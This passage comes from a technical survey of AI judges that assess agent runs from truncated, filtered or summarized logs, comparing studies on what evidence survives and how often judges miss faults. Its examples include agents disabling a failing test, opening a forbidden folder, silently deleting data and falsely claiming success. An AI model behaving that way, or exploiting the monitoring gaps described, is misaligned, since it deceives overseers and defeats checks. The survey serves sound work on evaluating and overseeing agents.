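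Recall can be misleading. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 99% recall by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, but its paired discrimination was −1 point.

### What a scripted desk can and can't show

The reply-only judge's score of zero would hold for any model, because it follows from identical inputs. The other numbers depend on the setup, which was easy in several ways. The prompt listed the fault types with examples, and one example, looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, was exactly one of the inserted faults. In 75 runs, the reply also stated the authorized amount although the agent had refunded a different one, and a real agent's run might not contain that contradiction.

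The runs were also very short. The step-checking judge read about 1,000 tokens per run, including its instructions, less than a hundredth of the length of an average OSWorld-Pro run. The experiment shows that a judge can overlook a fault in a short record, but it doesn't measure how much more a judge overlooks in a long one.

Mohammadi also had the 14B model act as the agent in 60 runs. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it caught 44 of the 50 inserted early stops in the same round of tests. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The inserted early stops ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the case, which is easier to recognize as stopping early.

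The judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, as few as 55% of its flags might be correct.

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design on more realistic material. It started from runs of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. A language model rewrote one step, or one passage of the report, to contain a particular fault, and two people checked each original and its altered version. The judge scored both versions and was correct if it scored the original higher.

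The judges could read the whole run or report, but the best judge succeeded on only 45.7% of faults in reasoning, 54.5% in tool use and 47.5% in reports. Ties counted as failures, so guessing wouldn't necessarily give 50%. On the reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 improved from 22.9% to 56.4% when it judged individual steps instead of the whole run, so many of its earlier failures came from overlooking evidence it could recognize.

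Judges were better, however, at noticing shallow reflection and drifting off topic when they read the whole run, since a single step may not contain the evidence. The edits that inserted the faults left the surrounding steps unchanged, whereas a real mistake usually affects what the agent does next. The inserted faults could therefore be harder to notice, because they had no consequences, or easier, because they didn't fit the steps around them.

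### Can the judge tell that something is missing?

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether five leading models, acting as judges, could report that their view was incomplete. In its simulated workflows, an early step picks a reference to the wrong record, such as the wrong order. Nothing looks wrong until several steps later, when the workflow updates that record and a final check fails.

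Whether evidence is missing depends on the question. When five models saw a run's event types, statuses and tool calls but not its tool results, they almost always detected that the run had failed, since the failed check was still visible. But they found the step that caused the failure at most 0.5% of the time. With the full record, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found that step 97.2% of the time, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it 33.8% of the time. Since the other two models usually found the step, the evidence was evidently in the record, and most of Qwen's errors came from overlooking it.

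Zhu and Pu then made pairs of views that were identical byte for byte but came from runs with different faulty steps, so the only supportable answer was "insufficient evidence", which the prompt allowed. No model named a step when the view was sparse. When it was detailed, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case.

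Asking the models to rule out alternatives before answering lowered the rates to 0% for Opus, 13.9% for Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for the other two. It also led Sol to withhold an answer more often when the evidence was sufficient. A compressed view may be more dangerous if it reads like a complete account, because the judge has less reason to suspect that something is missing.

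### How to test a compressed view

A developer can separate the two problems by checking the view before checking the judge.

1. Choose runs that people have confirmed as successful. Insert one known fault into a copy of each, preferably by changing an action and replaying the rest. Swapping the instruction, as Lù and colleagues did for AgentHorizon, also creates known failures, but it doesn't add a faulty step to look for.
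2. Compress both versions with the same settings and check whether the fault survived. If the two views are identical, the evidence is missing. If they differ, someone who knows the fault has to decide whether a reader could recognize it from what is left. Model-written summaries always need this check, because two summaries of the same run can differ by chance.
3. Give the judge both views, in separate requests and without saying which is which, and record its verdicts.

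| | Judge flags the faulty run | Judge passes the faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Fault survived | Detected, if the judge passes the clean version | Overlooked |
| Fault didn't survive | Flagged for another reason | Missing |

The test should also include harmless edits, such as rewording a step. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for testing judges, combines edits that change the meaning with edits that don't, and its tests showed that formatting or paraphrasing alone could cause errors. Adding steps that accomplish nothing is another useful control, because Wang, Hu and colleagues found that some judges prefer needless tool calls.

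Finally, the developer should run the judge on the full records of the same pairs. Suppose the view keeps 60 of 100 inserted row deletions and the judge flags 30 of them, with no false alarms. With this view, a better prompt or model could at most double the judge's recall. If the judge catches 45 with the full record, the view hides more faults than it helps the judge notice. If it catches only 20, the shorter view is better even though it loses 40 of the deletions.

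## What does a judge miss when it sees only the end of a run?

The simplest way to shorten a run is to truncate it, which takes a few lines of code and no extra model. How much evidence this removes depends on where in the run the evidence is.

| What the judge reads | A task it suits | A task it can't serve |
|---|---|---|
| The final state, often just the last screenshot | Turning on a setting, where the settings page shows the new value | Finding the cheapest refundable hotel, which depends on filters set several pages earlier |
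| The last N screenshots | Filling in a form, where the last pages show the entries and the confirmation | Emailing a file and then tidying a folder, where the agent chose the recipient before the last N screenshots |
| The beginning and end of a text log | Fixing a bug, where the log ends with test results | Fixing a bug without changing the tests, where the agent disabled a failing test midway |
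| Whatever fits in the context window | A run that is slightly too long and ends with cleanup | A run whose result is in the part that doesn't fit |

The last page of a run is enough when it shows every detail that matters. A booking confirmation with the dates, the room and the price lets a judge check all three. But a hotel's own page doesn't show whether another hotel was cheaper, and a "message sent" notice may not name the recipient. The hardest case is when the agent reaches a correct result but takes a forbidden step along the way. If the user asked for a report and told the agent not to open the payroll folder, the finished report may look the same whether or not the agent opened it, and then no judge could find the violation from the report alone.

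The last screenshot can also miss part of the outcome. If the user wanted speaker notes on all thirty slides, the screenshot may show only one slide.

When software shortens a log to fit the context window, it can remove the outcome if it cuts the end, or the user's instruction if it cuts the beginning. Without the instruction, the judge in AgentHorizon passed nearly everything. Keeping both ends of the log avoids both problems but loses the middle.

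### Two designs from 2024

Many later judges resemble one of two early designs. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the user's instruction, the list of the agent's actions, the last screenshot (or a text description of it), and the agent's reply to the user. The judge wrote out its reasoning and then answered "success" or "failure".

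The action list lets this judge catch some mistakes that the last screenshot doesn't show. The prompt warned that an agent asked for a shop's top-searched items should have sorted them by number of searches, and in one run the judge noticed that the agent had skipped this step. In another run, all the judges overlooked an error message on the final page.

With GPT-4V, the judge agreed with the automatic checks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, on 80.6% of runs. A judge that always answered "failure" would have been right about 84% of the time, because the agent succeeded on only 15.6% of the tasks. Still, using the verdicts to decide when the agent should try again raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms.

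*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) left out the action list and kept more images. Its judge received the task, the agent's answer and the last *k* screenshots. The paper compared the judge's verdicts on 300 tasks with those of people who had seen every screenshot and action. The runs were short, at most 15 steps each.

The two error rates in the table are estimates. They assume that people passed 59.1% of these runs, the agent's success rate on the full benchmark according to human evaluators.

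| Screenshots | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Runs the judge passed | Estimated false negative rate | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% | 31% | 16% |
| Last 2 | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Last 3 | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% | 20% | 17% |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% | 13% | 17% |

If the estimates are roughly right, showing the judge only the last screenshot made it fail more good runs but hardly changed how many bad runs it passed. This may be because He and colleagues told the judge in its prompt not to assume anything the screenshots didn't show, and a single screenshot often can't confirm every part of a task.

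The prompt also instructed the judge to trust a screenshot that contradicted the agent's answer, but to believe anything in the answer that the screenshots didn't show. That rule is risky with a shortened record, because the cut may remove the screenshot that contradicts the agent. Invented or incomplete answers accounted for 21.8% of the agent's failures. For instance, an agent asked for the cheapest product might name a cheap one on the screen without sorting the list.

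Pan and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adding earlier screenshots didn't improve their judge, and suspected that the models of the time handled long inputs poorly. This seems to conflict with the WebVoyager results. One possible reason is that their judge already had the action list, which gave it some information about the earlier steps. The WebVoyager judge could get that information only from screenshots.

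In the run with the deleted taxi fare, the last three screenshots all come after the deletion, so a WebVoyager judge with *k* = 3 would see a tidy sheet with four rows. A judge with the action list would catch the deletion if the log contained "delete row 6", but probably not if it contained only a click at coordinates.

### Recent judges still start from the end

Judges of this kind are still in use in 2026. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a judge that first reads the action history and the most recent screenshots. If these aren't enough to decide, it can have a second model inspect the application the agent left open. On desktop tasks, the judge's verdicts matched automatic checks on 74.09% of runs without this inspection and 82.00% with up to two rounds of it.

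So the initial view often lacked something important. It is unclear how much of this the earlier screenshots showed, because Wang, Lu and colleagues didn't test the same judge on the full recording. They also examined 33 cases in which no number of screenshots would have been enough, because the recording lacked the deciding evidence. In one, the agent was supposed to disable a presentation feature called Presenter Console, but the setting that would confirm this never appeared on screen.

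A fixed N also covers a smaller share of longer runs. Five screenshots are a third of a 15-step run but 2% of a 250-step run. In AgentHorizon, a judge with only the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing.

### Coding runs that don't fit

The clearest measurements of how a length limit affects text come from coding agents. Developers often have an agent attempt a task many times and use a reward model to choose which attempt to submit. Hidden tests then determine whether the chosen attempt's *patch*, its final set of code changes, solves the task.

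In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads the whole run and the patch and estimates the probability that the patch works. They tested it on 32 attempts at each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Runs that exceeded the model's context window got no score, so it couldn't select them.

| Context window (tokens) | Runs that could be scored | Tasks solved by the selected attempts |
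|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The agent was probably Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. If so, selecting an attempt with a window of 32,000 tokens or less was about as good as picking one at random.

The longest runs seem to have a disproportionate effect on the success rate. Extending the window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens made another 76% of the runs scorable and raised the success rate by 3.2 points. Extending it from 64,000 to 256,000 added only 12% of the runs but raised the success rate by another 3.8 points. Shum and colleagues point out that difficult tasks tend to produce long runs, so a short window removes correct solutions to the tasks where they are hardest to find.

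The last row is harder to explain this way. Doubling the window from 128,000 tokens made room for only about 80 more of the 16,000 runs, yet the selected attempts solved seven more tasks. A few of those runs may have been the only correct solutions to their tasks. The gain could also be due to chance, or to differences in training if each row used a separate reward model.

This experiment measures how much ignoring long runs hurts selection, but not the effect of shortening them. A judge would still score a truncated run, and that score might be good enough to help with selection. Testing this would require cutting the same long runs in several ways and comparing the judge's choices with those it makes from the full text.

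Short windows were common in earlier work. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes a verifier trained only on runs of up to 32,000 tokens. That limit would exclude seven of every eight runs in the table.

Dropping long runs can also make a judge's accuracy look more general than it is. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge to explain its verdicts on coding runs. They first discarded runs that had no patch or exceeded 64,000 tokens, which removed 16% of the data. The judge classified 78% of the remaining test runs correctly, but it passed 36% of the failed ones. Neither figure applies to the discarded runs, which may be harder to judge.

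Larger context windows may not solve this for long. Hu and Chong cite LoLBench, a benchmark of large changes to big software systems, where runs have between 53 and 532 turns and average millions of tokens. That total may include text that the agent's software sent again at every turn, but such runs could still easily exceed 256,000 tokens.

The end of a coding run isn't obviously the best part to keep if the run has to be cut. Researchers cut runs to 32,000 tokens to train a coding agent for *SERA* (2026), and keeping the earlier turns worked better than cutting at random. They suspect the final steps mostly concern submitting a solution the agent has already finished. A judge has different needs from an agent in training, since it should see the patch and the last test results, but the last few messages may contain little more than a submission command and a positive summary.

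### When the end is enough

One reason to read only the end of a run is that it costs less. Five full-size screenshots take about 12,000 tokens under OpenAI's formula, compared with about 145,000 for an average OSWorld-Pro run. For a developer who judges thousands of short, simple attempts, that saving may be worth some extra errors, particularly if a person or a more expensive judge reviews the doubtful cases.

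The developer also has to be able to tolerate the kinds of mistakes the cheaper judge makes. In Pan and colleagues' retry experiments, false negatives did more harm than false positives. An agent told to redo a successful attempt nearly always failed the next time, while a false positive only denied it another try. The extra false negatives from judging a single screenshot would therefore be a serious drawback for retries. A developer collecting training examples might accept them, because discarding a good run is often less harmful than keeping a bad one.

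A shorter record also contains fewer distractions, such as the agent's own claims of success. *R2E-Gym* (2025) examined which passages a verifier gave the most weight when it wrongly passed a failed coding run. One was the agent's announcement that its fix worked, which a verifier reading only the patch would not have seen.

Yet the verifier did better overall when it was given the run. The researchers trained separate versions of it on different inputs and had each choose among 26 attempts per task. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of tasks.

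| What the verifier read | Accuracy on single runs | Tasks solved by the selected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |
| Run without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch and full run | 71.8% | 42.8% |

Even the agent's thoughts helped on balance, although they sometimes misled the verifier. The verifier was a fairly small model from 2024, so a current model might be better at discounting an agent's claims, or at judging the patch without the rest of the run.

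These results also weaken the argument that a judge can skip the earlier steps when only the outcome counts. The labels came from tests of the final code, so they did not depend on how the agent got there. Seeing the run still helped, probably because it contained evidence about the outcome, such as error messages and the results of the agent's own tests.

The exception is a judge that can examine the outcome directly. *Dockerless* (2026) trains a verifier that explores the code repository before it gives a verdict on a patch. The verifier can look up how the changed code fits with the rest of the program, so it depends less on what the agent printed.

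A developer can decide how much of the end to keep by marking, in a sample of human-labeled failed runs, the last step where the deciding evidence is still visible. If that step is usually among the last few, the judge needs only a short section from the end.

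## Can fixed rules shorten a text log and keep the signs of failure?

Truncation drops text based on its position. A rule can instead select text by its content, for instance by keeping every tool output that contains the word "error". Such rules preserve failures that produce a recognizable message, but they often lose other failures because the text contains nothing for the rule to match.

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually complete set of such rules in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*. Their system, LiteTrajEval, reduces the text log of a run to a fixed number of characters, and a judge reads the result in one request. Huawei uses it to evaluate an agent that investigates cloud outages.

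### How LiteTrajEval shortens a log

A language model writes the rules in advance, once for each kind of agent. The system first collects the outputs of many past steps, standardizes details that change every time (timestamps, web addresses, file paths), and groups outputs that share most of their words. The model reads examples from these groups and writes patterns that indicate trouble. Developers can review and edit the patterns.

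The rules shorten a new run without using a model. If an output matches a pattern, the step gets the status *warning* or *error*. Every other step gets *ok*, which means only that no rule matched.

The system then rewrites tool results in more compact formats. JSON, a common data format, usually repeats each field name for every record, so a list of 200 orders with five fields contains 1,000 field names. A table with the same data needs only five. After that, the system goes through the outputs in order and puts a short marker in place of any text that appeared in an earlier step. Each step stays in the log, so the judge can still see that the agent acted twice.

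If the log is still too long, the system divides the remaining characters among the steps by status. Each status has a floor, a length below which the system avoids cutting an output. The floor is lowest for ok steps and highest for errors. The system starts with the ok outputs, shortening the longest one to the length of the next longest, then shortening both together, and so on. It moves on to warnings only when every ok output has reached its floor, and to errors only after the warnings.

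Suppose five outputs have to fit into 14,000 characters, and the floors are 500 characters for an ok output, 1,500 for a warning and 3,000 for an error. These floors are invented, since Phan and colleagues don't publish theirs.

| Output | Status | Original length | After the first cut | After the second cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ok | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| B | ok | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
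| C | ok | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| D | warning | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| E | error | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 26,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |

The first cut shortens A to the length of B, and the second shortens both to the length of C. That reaches the budget, so the warning and the error stay whole. With a budget of 12,000, the algorithm would cut all three ok outputs to 500 characters and then start cutting the warning.

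Output A loses nine tenths of its text, so the judge may never see the decisive mistake if it is in that output and no rule matched it. The two flagged outputs take up 11,000 of the 14,000 characters, even if the agent recovered from both problems a step later.

Floors also stop helping when a run has too many steps. In a run of 250 ok steps with long outputs, floors of 500 characters would add up to 125,000. If the budget were 50,000, the algorithm would fall back on its last resort and cut off whatever doesn't fit.

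### Choosing what to keep within a step

Once a step has its share of the characters, the system has to decide which passages of the output to keep. It uses *maximal marginal relevance*, a method from document search that dates from 1998. The system picks one passage at a time, always the one with the highest score:

score(u) = λ · sim(u, a) − (1 − λ) · max over v in S of sim(u, v)

Here u is a candidate passage, and a is a reference text made from the user's task and the step's input. S is the set of passages already picked from this output, and v is any one of them. The function sim measures how similar two texts are. The first term raises a passage's score for relevance, and the second lowers it for similarity to the closest match among the passages already picked. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

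With λ = 0.7, a passage with a relevance of 0.8 that nearly repeats an earlier pick (similarity 0.9) scores 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. A less relevant passage (0.5) with mostly new content (similarity 0.1) scores 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32, so the system picks the second passage.

This method works best when the evidence resembles the task. If the user asked for the total March travel costs, lines with travel costs will score well. A line reporting that the agent removed a row may score poorly, because the user never mentioned removing anything. So the method is probably weak at finding side effects, although nobody seems to have tested this.

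### How much of a log is repetition?

Removing repeats is one of the safer ways to shorten a log, and coding runs contain many of them. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) examined 100 runs of one coding agent and found that nearly every run began with a list of all the files in the project, including cache files irrelevant to the task. The editing tool also returned each passage after changing it, so the log repeated code that the agent had just read and typed.

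*TraceLite* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between outputs in runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. About 42% of the outputs shared text with at least one other output in the same run, usually one only a few steps away. But the median overlap between two outputs was only 5.9% of their lines, so removing repeats saves much less than 42% of the text.

In one of their examples, an agent fixing a bug in Django, a Python web framework, displayed its code changes at step 3 and again at step 5. The output at step 5 also contained a new configuration error from a test command. A rule that replaced the whole output because most of it was a repeat would delete that error. LiteTrajEval keeps the error by replacing only the repeated part.

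The repetition can also be evidence. An agent that makes the same failing call five times is stuck, and a judge needs to know that. Deleting the repeated steps would hide the problem, but a marker such as "same output as step 12" shows it in a few characters, perhaps more clearly than five copies of a long error message.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) shortened logs this way in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* because many were too long for the judges' context windows. They kept each agent's instructions and new messages and removed the repeated conversation history. On one set of test runs, a group of specialized judges then found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked, so the shortened logs evidently still contained the evidence for most of the errors.

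### How well did LiteTrajEval do?

Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on failed runs from Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and work with files, and tau-retail, a simulated shop where an agent handles customers' requests. The annotations of where each run failed come from *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Phan and colleagues also used that paper's system, AgentRx, as the baseline. It checks a run's steps against generated constraints before a judge names the decisive step.

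In the table, "detected" is the share of failed runs in which the method named at least one faulty step. "Located" is the share of annotated failures in those runs for which the method named a step within three steps of the failure. LiteTrajEval had a budget of 50,000 characters per run.

| Method | Magentic-One, 44 runs: detected | Located | tau-retail, 29 runs: detected | Located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
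| AgentRx with GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 45.4% | 86.2% | 59.2% |
| LiteTrajEval with GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 82.1% |
| LiteTrajEval with Gemini-3-flash | 95.4% | 77.6% | 86.2% | 77.8% |
| LiteTrajEval with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 100% | 73.1% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Status rules alone, no judge | 56.8% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 54.5% |

With the same model, LiteTrajEval located far more of the failures than AgentRx did, at about a sixth of the cost. This is good evidence that a single request with a shortened log can be enough for a useful diagnosis.

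The size of the advantage is less certain, because the measure favors a judge that names several steps. AgentRx picks one decisive step per run, while the LiteTrajEval judge can list any number of steps without a penalty for wrong ones. The 44 Magentic-One runs contain 78 annotated failures, so a method that names one step per run can match at most 56% of them, unless a step is close to two failures. With a tolerance of three steps either way, three well-spaced guesses would cover 21 of the 36 steps in the median tau-bench run in Barke and colleagues' collection. Phan and colleagues don't report how many steps their judge named on average.

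The team also ran AgentRx in its cheapest configuration. It is unclear whether the model wrote the status rules from the same runs the team used for testing. If so, the rules would look better than they are.

Phan and colleagues report no test of LiteTrajEval's own judge on the uncut logs, which is the bigger gap for anyone choosing what a judge should read. AgentRx's judge reads the whole run, but it also receives a list of violated constraints and works from different instructions, so comparing the two judges doesn't isolate the effect of shortening. Testing LiteTrajEval's judge on the full logs would have been feasible, because the longest has 360,899 characters, or about 90,000 tokens at four characters a token, which fits in the context windows of leading models. Without that test, we can't tell whether shortening the logs helped the judge, hurt it or made no difference.

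Barke and colleagues had GPT-5 read runs without added evidence, and it identified the exact decisive step in 32.6% of Magentic-One runs and 29.9% of tau-bench runs. But they used a different model and a stricter measure, so those figures can't replace the missing test.

The tau-retail logs average 35,870 characters, well under the 50,000-character budget, so many needed no cuts beyond compact formats and repeat markers. The 82.1% result therefore comes mostly from nearly complete logs. The Magentic-One logs are a better test because they average 82,607 characters, and the longest would have had to lose about 86% of its text. But the results don't separate the runs that lost a little text from those that lost most of it.

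Every run in the test was a failure, so the test didn't measure false alarms, and a judge that flags every run could get a high detection rate. A developer who wants pass-or-fail verdicts therefore can't use these results to estimate how often a judge will raise false alarms or miss failures.

### Errors that no rule matches

The last row of the table shows that the rules on their own flagged something in 56.8% of the failed Magentic-One runs but only 31.0% of the failed tau-retail runs. In the other failed retail runs, the rules marked every step ok. The floors then give no step priority, and the algorithm trims the longest outputs.

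One of the retail runs shows why this happens. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The agent wrongly said this was possible, then called a tool that cancels whole orders. The tool worked as intended, so its output contained no error. A judge can recognize the mistake only by comparing the customer's request with what the tool did. The deleted taxi fare in the expenses example is similar, since a spreadsheet doesn't report an error when someone deletes a row.

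More rules can catch some of these cases. Mohammadi wrote eight for the simulated support desk, including rules on the order of the steps and the amounts of refunds. They caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But they caught none of the invented promises, because no rule covered the text of the reply, and none of the cases where the agent looked up the order again instead of the refund policy. Overall, the rules caught every fault that led to a wrong outcome and 43% of those that didn't.

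Mohammadi later tried a ninth rule that required the tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 of the wrong lookups, again without a false alarm on the scripted clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by an actual language model that the original rules had passed. A real agent can have good reasons to vary the order, so a rule that looks perfect on scripted runs may flag a lot of harmless behavior on real ones.

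False flags do less damage in a shortening system than in a judge, because they only reserve space for a step in the shortened log. But if the rules flag half the log, they no longer help much in choosing what to keep.

A developer could also prioritize steps by what they do, regardless of what their output looks like. Deletions, payments, sent messages and changes to settings are often short, so keeping them whole would use little of the budget. This would preserve the call that canceled the order. It wouldn't help with reading mistakes, such as overlooking a fee on page four of a long document.

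### The same judge with and without the text

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that is missing for LiteTrajEval. The same judge assessed a complete run and a version of it in which a marker replaced an earlier part of the history. The shortened version kept the most recent evidence, including the last tool call and its result. The comparison covered seven models and four ways of judging, on runs from four benchmarks.

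Of the verdicts that were correct with the complete record, 20.3% became wrong or disappeared with the shortened one. When the researchers restored the missing text, 79.8% of the lost verdicts recovered.

The figure isn't a 20-point drop in accuracy, because it leaves out runs that the judge got wrong with the full record and right with the short one. Some verdicts also changed because the judge's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In a smaller experiment with two models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered between 22.5% and 33.1% of the lost verdicts.

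The smaller experiment also tested whether an outline is enough. Restoring the order of the actions and the tool names, without the agent's inputs or the tools' outputs, recovered 34% to 54%. Restoring the exact text recovered 74% to 83%. LiteTrajEval keeps an outline of all the steps and part of the text, so it falls between the two. These results suggest that an outline alone can't make up for heavy cuts to the outputs.

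The judge's procedure affects how it responds to missing evidence. Another version of the test replaced several steps with one high-level action. A judge that answered directly then gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases it had previously got right, and almost never declined to answer. A judge that first had to check whether its evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% of the cases it had previously got right and no verdict in 24.0%. The second judge lost more correct verdicts overall, but a developer can respond to a missing verdict by sending the full record and has no warning when a verdict is wrong.

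### Keyword filters for code and build logs

Filters that look for words such as "error" are most likely to work on software tasks, where tools report many failures explicitly. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) used one to find the earliest decisive mistake in each of 102 failed coding runs. The filter kept outputs that contained a code change or a word such as "exception", "fail" or "invalid", and replaced the rest with markers. On average, it hid the outputs of 94.6% of the steps.

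The system found the exact step in 52.0% of the runs with this rule and 38.2% without it. Part of the improvement may come from extra investigation, because the judge could reopen any hidden output and did so for about a fifth of them. The system also used more tokens with the rule, 138,000 per run compared with 86,000 without it. A judge that had only the filtered log might do considerably worse.

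The system had the most trouble with early mistakes. It found only 19% to 26% of decisive mistakes in the first fifth of the run, depending on the model, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. Most of its wrong answers named a step that was too late, by 14.5 steps on average. Wang, Xie and Huo explain that a flawed plan often causes no visible problem until much later. A keyword filter may add to this bias, since it keeps the step where the error message appears and hides earlier outputs that misled the agent.

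*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compared several filters on the logs of 35 failed software builds. These logs record automated compiling and testing, not agent runs, but agents' logs often contain the same kind of text. Three models tried to diagnose each failure. The score combined several measures, such as whether the diagnosis gave the right category and mentioned the relevant files.

| What the model read | Average tokens | Score | Confidently wrong |
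|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0% |
| Last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 1.9% |
| Lines matching failure patterns, with nearby lines | 88,355 | 0.639 | 0% |
| The same, or the last 200 lines if the result exceeds 120,000 tokens | 19,753 | 0.666 | 1.0% |
| Output of an aggressive compression tool | 810 | 0.249 | 13.3% |

The full logs scored low largely because many were too long for the models, which then gave no diagnosis. A model with a larger context window would probably score higher on them. The differences among the three middle rows are small for a test of only 35 logs, and Oin warns that adding more cases could shift the scores by 0.05.

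The pattern filter does little to shorten logs that contain words like "error" or "failure" on nearly every line, for instance in the names of tests that passed. One log of about 10,000 lines still had 359,000 tokens after filtering. The fallback to the last 200 lines works because its length doesn't depend on what the log contains. Anyone who filters by keyword needs a similar limit.

The aggressive tool removed so much of the log that the models often reached a confident but wrong diagnosis. This is more worrying than giving no answer, as they did with the full log.

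*LogSage* (2025) makes such filters more selective by comparing a failed build log with logs of successful builds and ignoring lines that appear in both. It then takes the lines around each remaining error, ranks these blocks by how many strong signs of failure they contain, and keeps as many of the top-ranked blocks as fit. A developer with many successful runs of the same agent could try this, though agents vary more from run to run than builds do.

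More cautious filters remove less text. *LogSieve* (2026) cut 42% of the lines and 40% of the tokens from the build logs of 20 Android projects, with little reported loss in diagnosis quality. A log that is ten times too long needs a 90% cut, so this reduction isn't nearly enough.

### A few outputs may account for most of the length

Huawei's experience with LiteTrajEval suggests that developers may not have to shorten most of a log. The company's outage agent produces hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. Most outputs are short, but a few, such as system log search results, are very long. Phan and colleagues found that most of the reduction in length came from compacting these few outputs.

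It therefore makes sense for a developer to sort the outputs of some typical runs by length before writing any rules. If five of them make up 80% of the text, the developer can shorten only those five and leave every other step whole. Shortening them takes care, however, because an agent searches a system log to find out what went wrong, and a rule may cut the line it overlooked. Phan and colleagues suggest having a language model summarize just these outputs, since it could consider meaning, while their rules rely only on format and repetition.

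## What is lost when a model summarizes the steps before judging?

A language model that summarizes a log may keep an easily missed line about a canceled order and drop a page of unimportant warnings. But the judge then reads newly written text instead of the log, and that text may omit the deciding detail or mention something that never happened.

### Three forms of summary

A developer can have a model write one summary per step. In *DigiData* (2025), a project on agents that operate phone apps, a model describes each step in words, and the judge then reads all the descriptions together with the first and last screens.

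A *running summary* is a single text that a model updates as the run proceeds. Many agents shorten their own history this way when it gets too long, which developers call *compaction*. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup on coding agents in which the model condenses 21 steps at a time and leaves the latest ten unchanged. Each update starts from the previous summary, so older steps are summarized several times.

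The third form is a single account of the whole run, written after it ends. *GenMem* (2026) prompts a model for a numbered list of steps, the steps that most affected the answer, the concrete evidence, and any signs of success or failure. A judge that reads those signs is partly reading the summarizing model's verdict on the run.

Suppose an agent has to import 1,250 customer records into a database and then compare the database with the source file. At step 14, the import tool returns "1,248 rows imported, 2 rejected, code E41 (invalid date)". The agent tidies some folders, never makes the comparison, and reports that it has finished. The summaries below are invented but plausible.

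| Form | What the judge reads | Error code | Exact number | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step summaries | "Step 14: imported the customer records; two rows were rejected" | Lost | Kept | Noticeable, because no step in the list is a comparison |
| Running summary at step 30 | "Customer records imported, apart from a few rejected rows" | Lost | Lost | Unclear |
| Account of the whole run | "The agent imported the customer data and cleaned up the folders" | Lost | Lost, along with the rejections | Unclear |

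The missing comparison is the hardest to preserve, because a check that never happened leaves no text to summarize. If the summary has one entry per step, the judge can see that no entry is a comparison. In the other two forms, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the check or the model left it out of the summary.

### What disappears and what gets added

Omission is the easiest loss to measure. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) extracted 269 requirements and limits that users had set in 44 real coding sessions and checked whether each one survived the agent's next summary. About 19% didn't. The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests but 36.8% of *scope exclusions*, which tell the agent what to leave alone. When a second model did the checking, the overall loss was 24.5%.

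A judge usually gets the original instruction separately, so the summary can leave it out. But a limit that the user added halfway through exists only in the record. If the summary drops "don't touch the login page", an edit to that page looks like ordinary work to the judge.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries drop numbers, exceptions and edge cases first. In one example, the summary keeps the fact that a cancer drug works against several related enzymes but loses the measurements of how well it works against each.

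A summary can also present an agent's claim as fact. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, has separate error categories for claiming an action that isn't in the record and for claiming success despite evidence of failure. With the full record, a judge can check the agent's closing message against the tool outputs. If the summary reads "the agent verified the import", the judge can't tell whether that came from a tool or from the agent's own report.

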